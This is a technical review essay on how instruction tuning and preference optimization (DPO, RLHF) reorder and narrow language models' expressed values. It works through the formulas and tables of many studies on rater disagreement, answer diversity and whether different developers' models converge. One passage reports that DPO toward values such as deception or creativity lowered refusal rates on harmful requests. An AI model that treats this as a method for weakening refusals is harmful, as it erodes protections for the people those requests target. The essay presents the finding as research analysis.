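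The test itself produces some of the movement. Each scenario makes the model choose between two actions, so a model that starts to favor one value more often will usually favor others less often. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also repeated the experiment with instruction tuning in place of DPO and again moved models toward the target values, so preference optimization isn't the only stage that can reorder values. Because the first round of instruction tuning was deliberately neutral, the experiment doesn't show whether DPO can overturn priorities taught by instruction tuning.

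*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether preference optimization reorders values. The researchers used DPO to train eight models on each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty and deception. Some were base models, and others had already been instruction-tuned or fully post-trained. They trained on existing preference pairs in which only one response expressed the target value, swapping the labels where necessary to make that response the preferred one. The trained models then wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, and another model listed the values in each.

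The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values. A "prompt" here is an instruction to express the value.

| Starting model | No change | Prompt only | DPO only | Prompt and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Fully post-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

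DPO alone had a larger effect on the base model than on the others. Mistral's model showed the same pattern, where DPO raised the rate from 1.6% to 10.5% in the base version and from 2.8% to 4.5% in the post-trained one. This fits the view that preference optimization has less influence on a model whose values were shaped by an earlier stage. In the post-trained models, the prompt accounted for most of the combined method's effect.

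Related values often appeared with the target value. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for empathy expressed understanding, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. These pairs are near synonyms, which weakens the evidence. A labeling model may apply both "creative" and "innovative" to a text because of the same features. The team also used the same labeling model to select the training data and score the results. Human annotators who checked the training data confirmed the target value in about 77% of the examples overall, but in only 38% of those for empathy.

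The refusal results are more informative because nobody had directly trained that behavior. When Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, models trained and prompted for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before. Models trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused least of all. Preference data can therefore reduce refusals even when the value it favors has no obvious connection with safety.

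They also tested several values of β, the DPO setting that Bhatia and colleagues described confusingly. Models trained and prompted to express fairness did so in 82% of texts with β at 0.01, compared with 39% at 0.9. This supports the usual understanding that a smaller β lets DPO change a model more.

### Reordering need not diversify values

None of these studies reports that preference optimization increased profile contrast, the measure of how unequally a model weights its values. A rank correlation can't show such an increase, because it ignores the distances between scores. If the scores for honesty, kindness and luxury change from 1, 0 and −1 to 3, 0 and −3, the rank correlation between the old and new scores is 1, even though the contrast has tripled.

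Sun and colleagues compare training runs by the standard deviation of the changes in scores, not of the scores themselves. Large changes can leave the contrast between scores the same, as when a ranking is reversed, and smaller ones can remove it entirely, for example by moving all three scores to 0.

Whether contrast rises or falls also depends on where a model starts. In the invented example with copyright and luxury, the scores are furthest apart when the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers, and they are equal when it refuses half the time. Reducing refusals from 70% to 50% would flatten the profile, and reducing them to 30% would restore the original gap with the two values in reverse order. If instruction tuning only brought Olmo's safe values level with the others, DPO may have made the model's profile more distinct, which would fit the 2024 claim. But DPO may have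 flattened the profile if instruction tuning had put the safe values far ahead.

The team has released its evaluation and models, so someone could calculate the standard deviation of the scores at each stage. The base model's figure would need careful interpretation. If many of its replies are too incoherent to favor either value, its contests will be decided almost at random and its scores will be close to 0. Its profile would then look flat for much the same reason as in the sentence completions of Biedma and colleagues.

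The studies also don't report that answers became more varied. Their value rankings show which value a model usually favors, but they don't measure how much its replies to the same query vary. Karouzos and colleagues measured this variation in the same Olmo models and found that it fell on average during DPO, rising on only a few tasks. The same training stage can therefore change a model's priorities and make its answers more alike.

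Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also found signs of concentration. They trained three base models on survey questions, varying the share of answers that matched the majority view of one demographic group, such as Democrats, or of a contrasting group. After instruction tuning followed by DPO, the models favored the more common group by more than its share of the data. DPO also made the models highly confident whatever the mixture, which implies that their answers varied less.

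### Why other experiments found little drift

The results for Olmo conflict less with those of Bhatia and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Both teams may have observed the same change, because fewer refusals could explain much of the drift that Bhatia and colleagues measured with ordinary preference data. When a model stops refusing to discuss immigration, its position on a scale of support and opposition shifts only moderately, but in a ranking of 265 values, every value that refusing favors can change rank.

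Rankings also make small changes look large when many scores are close together. Suppose 265 scores are evenly spaced between −1.5 and 1.5. A value whose score rises by 0.2 then overtakes about 17 others, but its chance of beating a value it used to tie with rises only from 50% to 55%. Even a perfectly reliable ranking could therefore exaggerate how much the model's behavior has changed.

The form of the answers matters too. Nair and Wang (2026) compared the value preferences of five models, including an earlier Olmo, in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation between the two. Both teams discussed here used open-ended replies, but one classified positions on eleven political topics and the other rated how replies to a wide range of requests balanced two values, so a model could easily change on one test and not on the other.

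Part of the difference probably comes from the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how well further training could remove a model's existing preference. They instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into eleven versions that ranged from never siding with Democrats to almost always doing so, on questions where the majorities of the two parties disagree. A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions brought every version back to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and the more extreme versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions to become balanced.

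This suggests how the same method could produce both results. The small value gap in the Bhatia team's ordinary datasets provided little signal for DPO to change a model's position on immigration. If Olmo's pairs favored answering over refusing overall, they could still have reversed some of what instruction tuning had taught. Sun and colleagues got similar predictions from a seemingly random 1% of a dataset, which suggests that the signal was spread throughout it. The comparison is loose because the survey experiment used explicit opinions in multiple-choice form, while Olmo's data contained ordinary requests.

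Models also differ in how easily training changes them. *May research note*, an earlier version of the single-value experiments with only nine values, used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 because it was especially steerable. Bhatia and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models and did their own instruction tuning, so the smaller changes they found could be partly due to the models. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train the same instruction-tuned model on both kinds of preference data and score every version with both tests.

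## Why the training objectives concentrate answers, and when they need not

DPO barely changed models' stances in some experiments and reordered long rankings of values in others. The mathematics of the training objectives explains much of this difference. For each objective, we can work out how often a fully trained model would give each answer, and which data and settings would make its answers more or less varied than before.

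### Instruction tuning copies the spread of its data

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, cross-entropy. This is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gives to a response y from the training data. In the earlier example of training text split 60/40, a model that answered "yes" 90% of the time had a loss 0.45 bits above the lowest possible. This excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is 0 only if they are identical.

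This objective doesn't favor narrow answers, so instruction tuning narrows values only as far as its data are narrow. The data are often narrow, though: two models wrote most of the responses for Olmo 3 Think, and a single model wrote those in Alpaca. If the model that wrote the responses answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, the new model learns to do the same, even if people are split 60/40.

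Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure spread by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If the target answers split 60/40, this probability is 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), and if the model's answers split 90/10, it is 0.82. The ratio of the model's probability to the target's is then 1.58, and any ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform. They prove that the difference between the two probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the model's and target's distributions, calculated with natural logarithms. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore have nearly the same spread.

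A model trained on limited data can give answers that are too uniform or too varied. Suppose the target is a 60/40 split between two answers, and two training runs on small samples end at 80/20 and 40/60. The runs average 60/40, but two answers sampled from the same model match with probability 0.68 in the first run and 0.52 in the second. The average is 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the target, so random errors alone make answers too uniform on average. The starting point can have the opposite effect. If the target is 90/10 and training moves a model only from 50/50 to 70/30, its answers are still too varied.

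Skobelev and colleagues also tested this on opinions. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1 on every survey. A ratio of 1 means that a model's answers are as varied as people's, though the answers themselves may differ. More instruction tuning can therefore make a finished model's answers more varied, as it also did in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

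### What preference optimization aims for

RLHF maximizes the average reward of a model's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so β is the price of moving away from the reference. At the optimum, the following quantity is the same for every answer y, where r is the reward, π the new probability and π_ref the reference probability:

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to that answer would improve the objective. Solving for π gives the optimal distribution:

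π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means we calculate the right-hand side for every answer and then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. The formula is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes its use in control theory and in statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution and β corresponds to temperature. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but the formula doesn't apply to SimPO, which has no reference model.

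Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that predicts the raters correctly scores A higher by log(60/40), or 0.41. Preference optimization then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/β):

| β | A | B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.89 bits |
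| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.12 bits |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculates that at 0.1, a population split 80/20 produces a model that gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that such narrowing is the correct solution to the objective, not a failure of training.

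Lowering β can also increase profile contrast. Suppose answer A always puts kindness first, answer B always puts competence first, and 60% of raters prefer A in every dilemma. On the Bradley-Terry scale, kindness leads competence by 0.41 when β is 1 and by 4.05 when β is 0.1. This reduction in β makes the model's answers more uniform and its priorities ten times as pronounced. But contrast increases only if raters lean the same way across dilemmas.

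Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward and says the penalty works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because it keeps some probability on every answer the reference model can give.

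The formula supports blaming the reward for concentrating answers, because without a penalty the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer. But the guarantee that every answer keeps some probability means little in practice, since the minority answer in the 80/20 example has about a one-in-a-million chance. The stronger argument against the penalty is that one number, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model.

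### When the same formula widens the spread

Now suppose a reference model gives a neutral answer 95% of the time and a committed answer 5% of the time, as a model might after instruction tuning on many refusals. If 90% of raters prefer the committed answer, preference optimization multiplies its odds by 9^(1/β):

| | Neutral | Committed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
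| β = 1 | 68% | 32% | 0.91 bits |
| β = 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| β = 0.5 | 19% | 81% | 0.70 bits |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.00 bits |

Preference optimization with β at 1 triples the entropy of the model's answers, which is consistent with the 2024 claim that it diversifies them. With β at 0.1, the model concentrates its probability on the committed answer, and its answers become less varied than before.

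With two answers, entropy rises whenever the new split is closer to even than the old one. In this example, that happens when the odds of the committed answer grow by a factor between 1 and 361 (19²). If 90% of raters prefer the committed answer, this requires β above about 0.37, which is well outside the usual range. But with β at 0.1, the answers still become more varied if between 50% and 64% of raters prefer the committed answer.

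Stopping training early has a similar effect to using a larger β. The formula describes a fully trained model, but training changes the model gradually. A model going from 5% committed answers to almost 100% passes through an even split, so a developer who stops near that point gets varied answers whatever the value of β. Bhatia and colleagues measured a moderate fall in neutral answers after ordinary preference optimization, which could be because training stopped at such an intermediate point.

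Under the formula, preference optimization can also leave stances unchanged. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues make this point about checkable tasks, where all correct answers earn the same reward. Similarly, preference pairs with no value gap should preserve the balance of support and opposition from instruction tuning, as Bhatia and colleagues concluded.

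But a small β makes this balance fragile. Suppose a model is equally likely to give one supportive and one opposing reply, and the supportive reply scores 0.2 higher because it is better written. After training with β at 0.1, the model would give the supportive reply 88% of the time. Its stance would become more uniform even though the reward did not depend on opinions.

### One reward for raters who disagree

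The other proposed causes of narrowing concern how some answers come to have higher rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which affects the raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model. It can include a rater's identity or the instruction the rater received. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but when a reward model is trained on both sets, the data shows only which response won.

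They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to an alternative. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair of responses equally often.

The top-ranked response can differ from the one most raters like best. Suppose 60% of raters support a policy. They like a supportive reply most, then a balanced one, then a refusal. The other 40% like the balanced reply most, then the refusal, then the supportive reply.

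| Reply | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 60% over balanced, 60% over refusal | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% over supportive, 100% over refusal | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% over supportive, 0% over balanced | 20% |

The balanced reply gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers the supportive reply to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count. If the reference model gives the three replies equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the balanced reply about 95% of the time. The spread of answers collapses, but the range of viewpoints grows because the usual answer now presents both sides. Llama 2's chat model could be a real example, since its answers were less varied and mostly presented both perspectives.

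However, disagreement between raters isn't enough to cause narrowing. In the 60/40 example, the minority kept its 40% share when β was 1. It disappeared only when a smaller β amplified the difference in reward.

It also matters whether raters really disagree or just make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters of HH-RLHF disagree with each other 37% of the time, but they cite research that attributes much of this to random noise. Amplifying the majority's preference corrects minority ratings that are mistakes, but it removes the views of raters whose values differ, and a single reward score can't show which kind of disagreement is behind it.

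Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. It detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF without data on which raters had which instructions. This helps developers find disagreement, but they still have to decide how the language model should respond to it.

### A taste for typical text

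Raters who agree with each other could also narrow a model's answers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang team that tested 106 models on survey questions) proposed that raters have a "typicality bias". According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the finding, raters tend to favor responses that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

If two answers are equally good but raters add a bonus of c × log π_ref(y) for familiarity, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + c/β. When the reference model is split 60/40 and both c and β are 0.1, the power is 2 and the new split is 69/31. With β at 0.01, the power is 11 and the split is 99/1. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all shared the bias, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce their bias more closely.

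Raters' preference for familiar phrasing is a plausible cause of models' repetitive wording and jokes. It is less clear whether this preference also affects the values models express, because raters who like familiar phrasing don't necessarily like common opinions. A rater might prefer an unusual view stated clearly to a popular one stated clumsily.

The same team proposed verbalized sampling to get around the bias. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks the model for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this requires no training. If it produces more variety, the model must still have been capable of that variety after post-training.

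The benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for many answers at once, with the probabilities themselves adding little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to list all answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with verbalized sampling, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% and 89.3%.

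Similar evidence exists for opinions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) gave models survey questions on science, politics and values, and either asked for a single answer five times or asked the model to state the whole distribution of answers. For the strongest model in each of five families, the stated distributions matched people's answers better, with an average score of 80% compared with 64% for the repeated single answers.

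Part of this gap comes from the method, since five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 can give only a rough and rather narrow distribution. Estimating how many people trust vaccines is also a factual task. A model can predict that opinion is divided and still always give the same opinion itself.

### Small or similar groups of raters

A reward model can at best represent the people who rated the responses. If a population is split 60/40 and a developer asks five people at random, there is a 32% chance that most of them prefer the minority answer. A small β amplifies this sampling error. With an even reference model and β at 0.1, raters split 55/45 produce a model that gives the first answer 88% of the time, while raters split 45/55 produce one that gives it 12% of the time.

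Asking more people for ratings helps only if their preferences differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. So the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which barely helps most users but seriously harms those who need the money. More ratings from the same customers would only confirm the result. Because this is a thought experiment, it doesn't show how much real groups of raters narrow a model's answers.

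Raters can only choose between the responses they see. If both responses in every preference pair express the same values on immigration, even a large and diverse group of raters can't pass on its disagreement to the model.

### Methods that preserve or restore variety

Slocum and colleagues tested the role of the objective by changing it. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, weighted by α, and a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference model, weighted by β. If α equals β, the result is ordinary RLHF or DPO. For two answers, with p as the share of raters who prefer an answer, the optimum is:

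π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

When α is 1, the method no longer amplifies the majority. If the reference model is evenly split and the raters are split 60/40, the trained model is also split 60/40. In the example where the reference model was 95% neutral, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 gives 87% committed answers, close to the raters' 90%.

Quality falls if α is too large, so the best results came from intermediate values. One of the team's main settings had α at 0.2 and β at 0.1. By the formula, these values turn a 60/40 split among raters into 88/12, which is much better than 98/2 but far from proportional.

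One of their tests concerns political values. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, had each version write 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and had GPT-4o mini rate the replies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). At this setting, ratings of replies to the same statement varied more than with standard DPO.

Raising the sampling temperature of the DPO model to 1.4 increased variety by a similar amount, but many replies broke down into gibberish. The judge rated one of these as strong agreement, so some of that variety was probably noise. Soft Preference Learning's replies stayed more coherent because it evens out the probabilities of whole responses, while a higher temperature makes each token more random. The test measures only how varied the opinions are, not whether they match those of any population.

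The extra variety can make a single answer less accurate. On school mathematics problems of medium difficulty, a mild version of the method reduced the success rate on a single attempt from 9.0% to 5.8%. On hard problems, it raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 49% to 58%. Varied answers are useful when someone can check them and keep the best one, but a person who asks for advice usually gets only one answer.

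These experiments kept the training data the same and changed only the weight on variety, so they are good evidence that the objective itself causes some of the narrowing. They don't rule out the other causes, because a strong bonus for variety would also offset narrowing that came from biased raters.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but add a reward bonus for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. If two answers are equally good but the reference model gives one 5% of the time and the other 95%, a bonus of 0.29 for the rarer answer makes them equally common when β is 0.1. They report more variety with no loss of quality in both language models and a model that designs molecules. To apply this method to opinions, someone would first have to decide which answers are good enough that they should be equally common.

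Other methods change the data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects preference data so that rare, high-quality responses aren't lost.

The most direct approach is to train on the shares of people who gave each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. These are the average Wasserstein distances between the model's answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match:

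| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 |
| Best single temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Training on human answer shares, tested on new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question isn't a practical method, because it requires knowing people's answers in advance. But doing so halved the distance, and since temperature can't change which option a model favors most, this suggests that much of the mismatch came from how concentrated the answers were. Some of the gain may only reflect that fairly even answers tend to score well on this kind of measure.

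The effects of such training can be hard to predict. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost much of its ability to write creatively.

Kambhatla and colleagues left the models unchanged and corrected their answers afterward. They used regression to learn, for example, that when a model gives an option 60%, the human share is usually lower. This improved the match with people's answers by an average of 16.3%, sometimes after only a few examples. But the correction may depend little on what the model answered. For the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen corrected scores for the main models without demographic prompts were exactly 80.3%. We would expect this if the regression often produced the same generic distribution.

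A model can match a population's overall distribution of answers exactly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal-sized groups: one chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50/50 split but is wrong about both groups.

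In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Taylor Sorensen (2025) examines whether a model has to lose variety to become a useful assistant. He finds that base models match varied distributions of answers better than instruction-tuned models do, but are worse at following instructions. His proposed method, Spectrum Tuning, trains models on more than 40 datasets of tasks with many valid answers, where the model has to infer the appropriate range of answers from the prompt. He reports that it improved both instruction following and several forms of pluralism.

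If that holds for larger assistants, narrowing results from particular data and objectives, and a model can learn to follow instructions without it. This would not show which data or objectives narrowed existing models, because training on varied answers can restore variety regardless of what removed it.

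## Whether models from different developers become more alike

Preference optimization can make each model's answers more uniform while making models from different developers less alike, because developers don't all reward the same answers. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, raters who split 55/45 produced a model that gave the first answer 88% of the time, and raters who split 45/55 produced one that gave it 12% of the time, so the models are 0.76 apart. But if both groups favor the first answer, with 65% of one developer's raters and 75% of the other's preferring it, both models give it more than 99% of the time and are only 0.002 apart, although the raters still differ by 10 percentage points.

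The 2024 claim that alignment diversifies values is most plausible for differences between models, since companies write different guidelines and hire different raters. Biedma and colleagues couldn't test it properly because they compared two closely related models with a mixed group of 23 others.

### Far from people, but not necessarily close to each other

Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values unlike those of any human population. They scored 106 models and some 95,000 survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values, which places every model and person in the same ten-dimensional space. They asked the models 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 invented situations that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy.

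Five language models voted on which values each question reflects, and some of the resulting labels are odd. For example, saying that friends are important in life counts toward both stimulation and conformity, so a high stimulation score doesn't necessarily mean a taste for excitement.

To compare a model's cloud of points with a country's, the team treats both as normal distributions and calculates the 2-Wasserstein distance, W. For a single value, the formula is:

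W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Here μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose a model's scores for self-direction have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a country's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. W² is then 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the difference in means accounts for 90% of it. With ten values, the squared difference in means becomes the squared distance between the centers of the two clouds. The squared difference in standard deviations becomes Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½), where the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the size and shape of each cloud. This term is zero if the clouds differ only in location.

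The two most different countries are 0.484 apart, and most models are further than that from even the closest country. The distance between the models' centers and the countries' centers accounts for 91.9% of the squared distance. Eleven of 21 representative models also vary less than any national population.

Neither result shows that models are close to each other. If every developer's training moved its model by the same amount in the same direction, all the models could end up far from people, but the distances between them wouldn't change. The low-variation finding compares one model's answers across situations with the answers of many people. A single person who answered the same questions in 625 situations might also give less varied answers than a country's population does.

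Zhang and colleagues don't report the average distance between pairs of models, but their figures for individual models allow a rough check:

| Model | Distance from human average | Highest-scoring values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
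| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

If one model is 1.505 from the human average and another is 0.536 from it, they must be at least 0.969 apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 therefore differ at least twice as much as the two most different countries. (This assumes that the distances refer to the original ten-value space, as the size of the numbers suggests.)

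Other models do look similar. Nine of the twelve models that the team classes as closed-source rank stimulation first, and all nine are closest to the same type of person, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only about 10.5% of survey respondents belong to this type. But six of the nine models come from OpenAI, so the similarity is partly evidence that one company's models resemble each other.

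### Llama and Qwen before and after tuning

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. These are the distances from the human center for some of the pairs:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.26 | 4.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 7.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.38 | 2.90 |
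| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.41 | 10.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 6.36 | 0.85 |

After tuning, 11 of the 24 Llama and Qwen pairs were closer to the human center and 13 were further away. Nine of the 18 Qwen pairs moved closer and nine moved further away, which doesn't fit the team's statement that tuning moved Qwen almost directly toward people. The range of distances also widened, from 1.6–4.9 to 0.9–7.7 for Llama and from 1.3–7.1 to 0.7–10.6 for Qwen.

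These numbers may not show real divergence, because they come from a two-dimensional map rather than the ten-value space. The team made the map with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar points close together but doesn't reliably preserve the distances between dissimilar ones. A model at 8 on the map therefore needn't be twice as far from people as a model at 4. The team also built the map around the human data, so models outside the human range can land side by side at its edge even if their scores differ a lot. This makes the team's pictures of models in tight clusters unreliable too.

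A model can also move much farther on the map than the change in its distance from the human center suggests. Qwen 2.5 7B's distance changed by only 0.375, but its direction from the center changed by 55.5 degrees. Together, these figures imply that it moved by at least 4.0.

The team also describes a regression that predicts a model's values from its size, its family and whether it has been instruction-tuned. This wouldn't settle whether models from different developers become more alike either, because it estimates a single effect of tuning for all families, and a shift that all families share leaves the distances between them unchanged.

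### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models from different developers often write similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then used another model to compare the answers' meanings. For answers to the same request, the average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

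DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two models gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models from Alibaba.

Answers to the same request always share at least a subject, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average that Jiang and colleagues found for any pair of models.

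Another of the original measurements is harder to explain by subject alone. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If no two models gave similar answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. The average of eight lies between these, so the models' answers overlap but still differ by model.

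Few of these requests reveal much about values. Two companies' models can advertise a phone case in the same words and still give different answers about the death penalty. The study is good evidence that models share phrases and ideas, but their values could still differ.

### Tuning in opposite directions

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests whether models favor a local custom or a personal preference when the two conflict. In one scenario, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host, as custom requires, or start while the food is still hot. The scenarios draw on two collections of cultural norms, one covering 75 countries and the other 149.

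Among the finished models, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference most often. Mistral almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly chose the custom too, and OLMo was in between.

Borah and colleagues then compared the open models with their base versions. Tuning made Llama much more willing to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more willing. It moved DeepSeek toward the custom, and moved Mistral further in that direction. We would expect these differences if developers train toward different targets. Borah and colleagues suggest that some training rewards respect for social norms, while other training rewards helpfulness to the individual user.

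Models that move in opposite directions can still become more alike. Llama and Mistral ended at opposite extremes, so the distance between them probably grew. But Qwen and DeepSeek both ended up mostly following custom. If their final rates of allowing the preference are about equal, Qwen must have started below that rate and DeepSeek above it, so they moved toward each other. For example, if Qwen went from allowing the preference in 15% of cases to 20%, and DeepSeek went from 35% to 22%, the gap between them would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2.

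The ranking of the models also depends on how researchers ask. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in 63 scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. On the same questions, Llama and GPT chose the customary option more often than people did, while Mistral chose it about as often. Llama was the most permissive model in the main test but apparently less permissive than Mistral in this one. A difference between two developers' models on one test may therefore not reflect a general difference in their values.

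### Different priorities, even under one specification

Finished models also prioritize different values when a request brings two into conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* compares five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favored efficiency. Models from different developers differed less clearly on other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity.

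The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' ratings on the 0-to-6 scale for how much a reply favors a value. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six models score 1 and the other six score 4. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, but this count can be high even if each pair rarely disagrees, because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed in only 2% of scenarios, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree in 74% of scenarios.

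The method is also more likely to detect differences than similarities. The team added versions of its scenarios in which the user already leans toward one side, and prioritized keeping high-disagreement scenarios when removing near-duplicates. To describe the models' priorities, a judge model listed the values each one expressed distinctively compared with the others. A value that all twelve models favored equally wouldn't appear in such a list, so the results can't show whether the models are more alike than different.

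The differences may come partly from the specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Specifications contain gaps and conflicting principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms have to resolve these conflicts, which gives them considerable discretion over which response ranks higher. Two companies could therefore adopt the same principles and still train models with different priorities.

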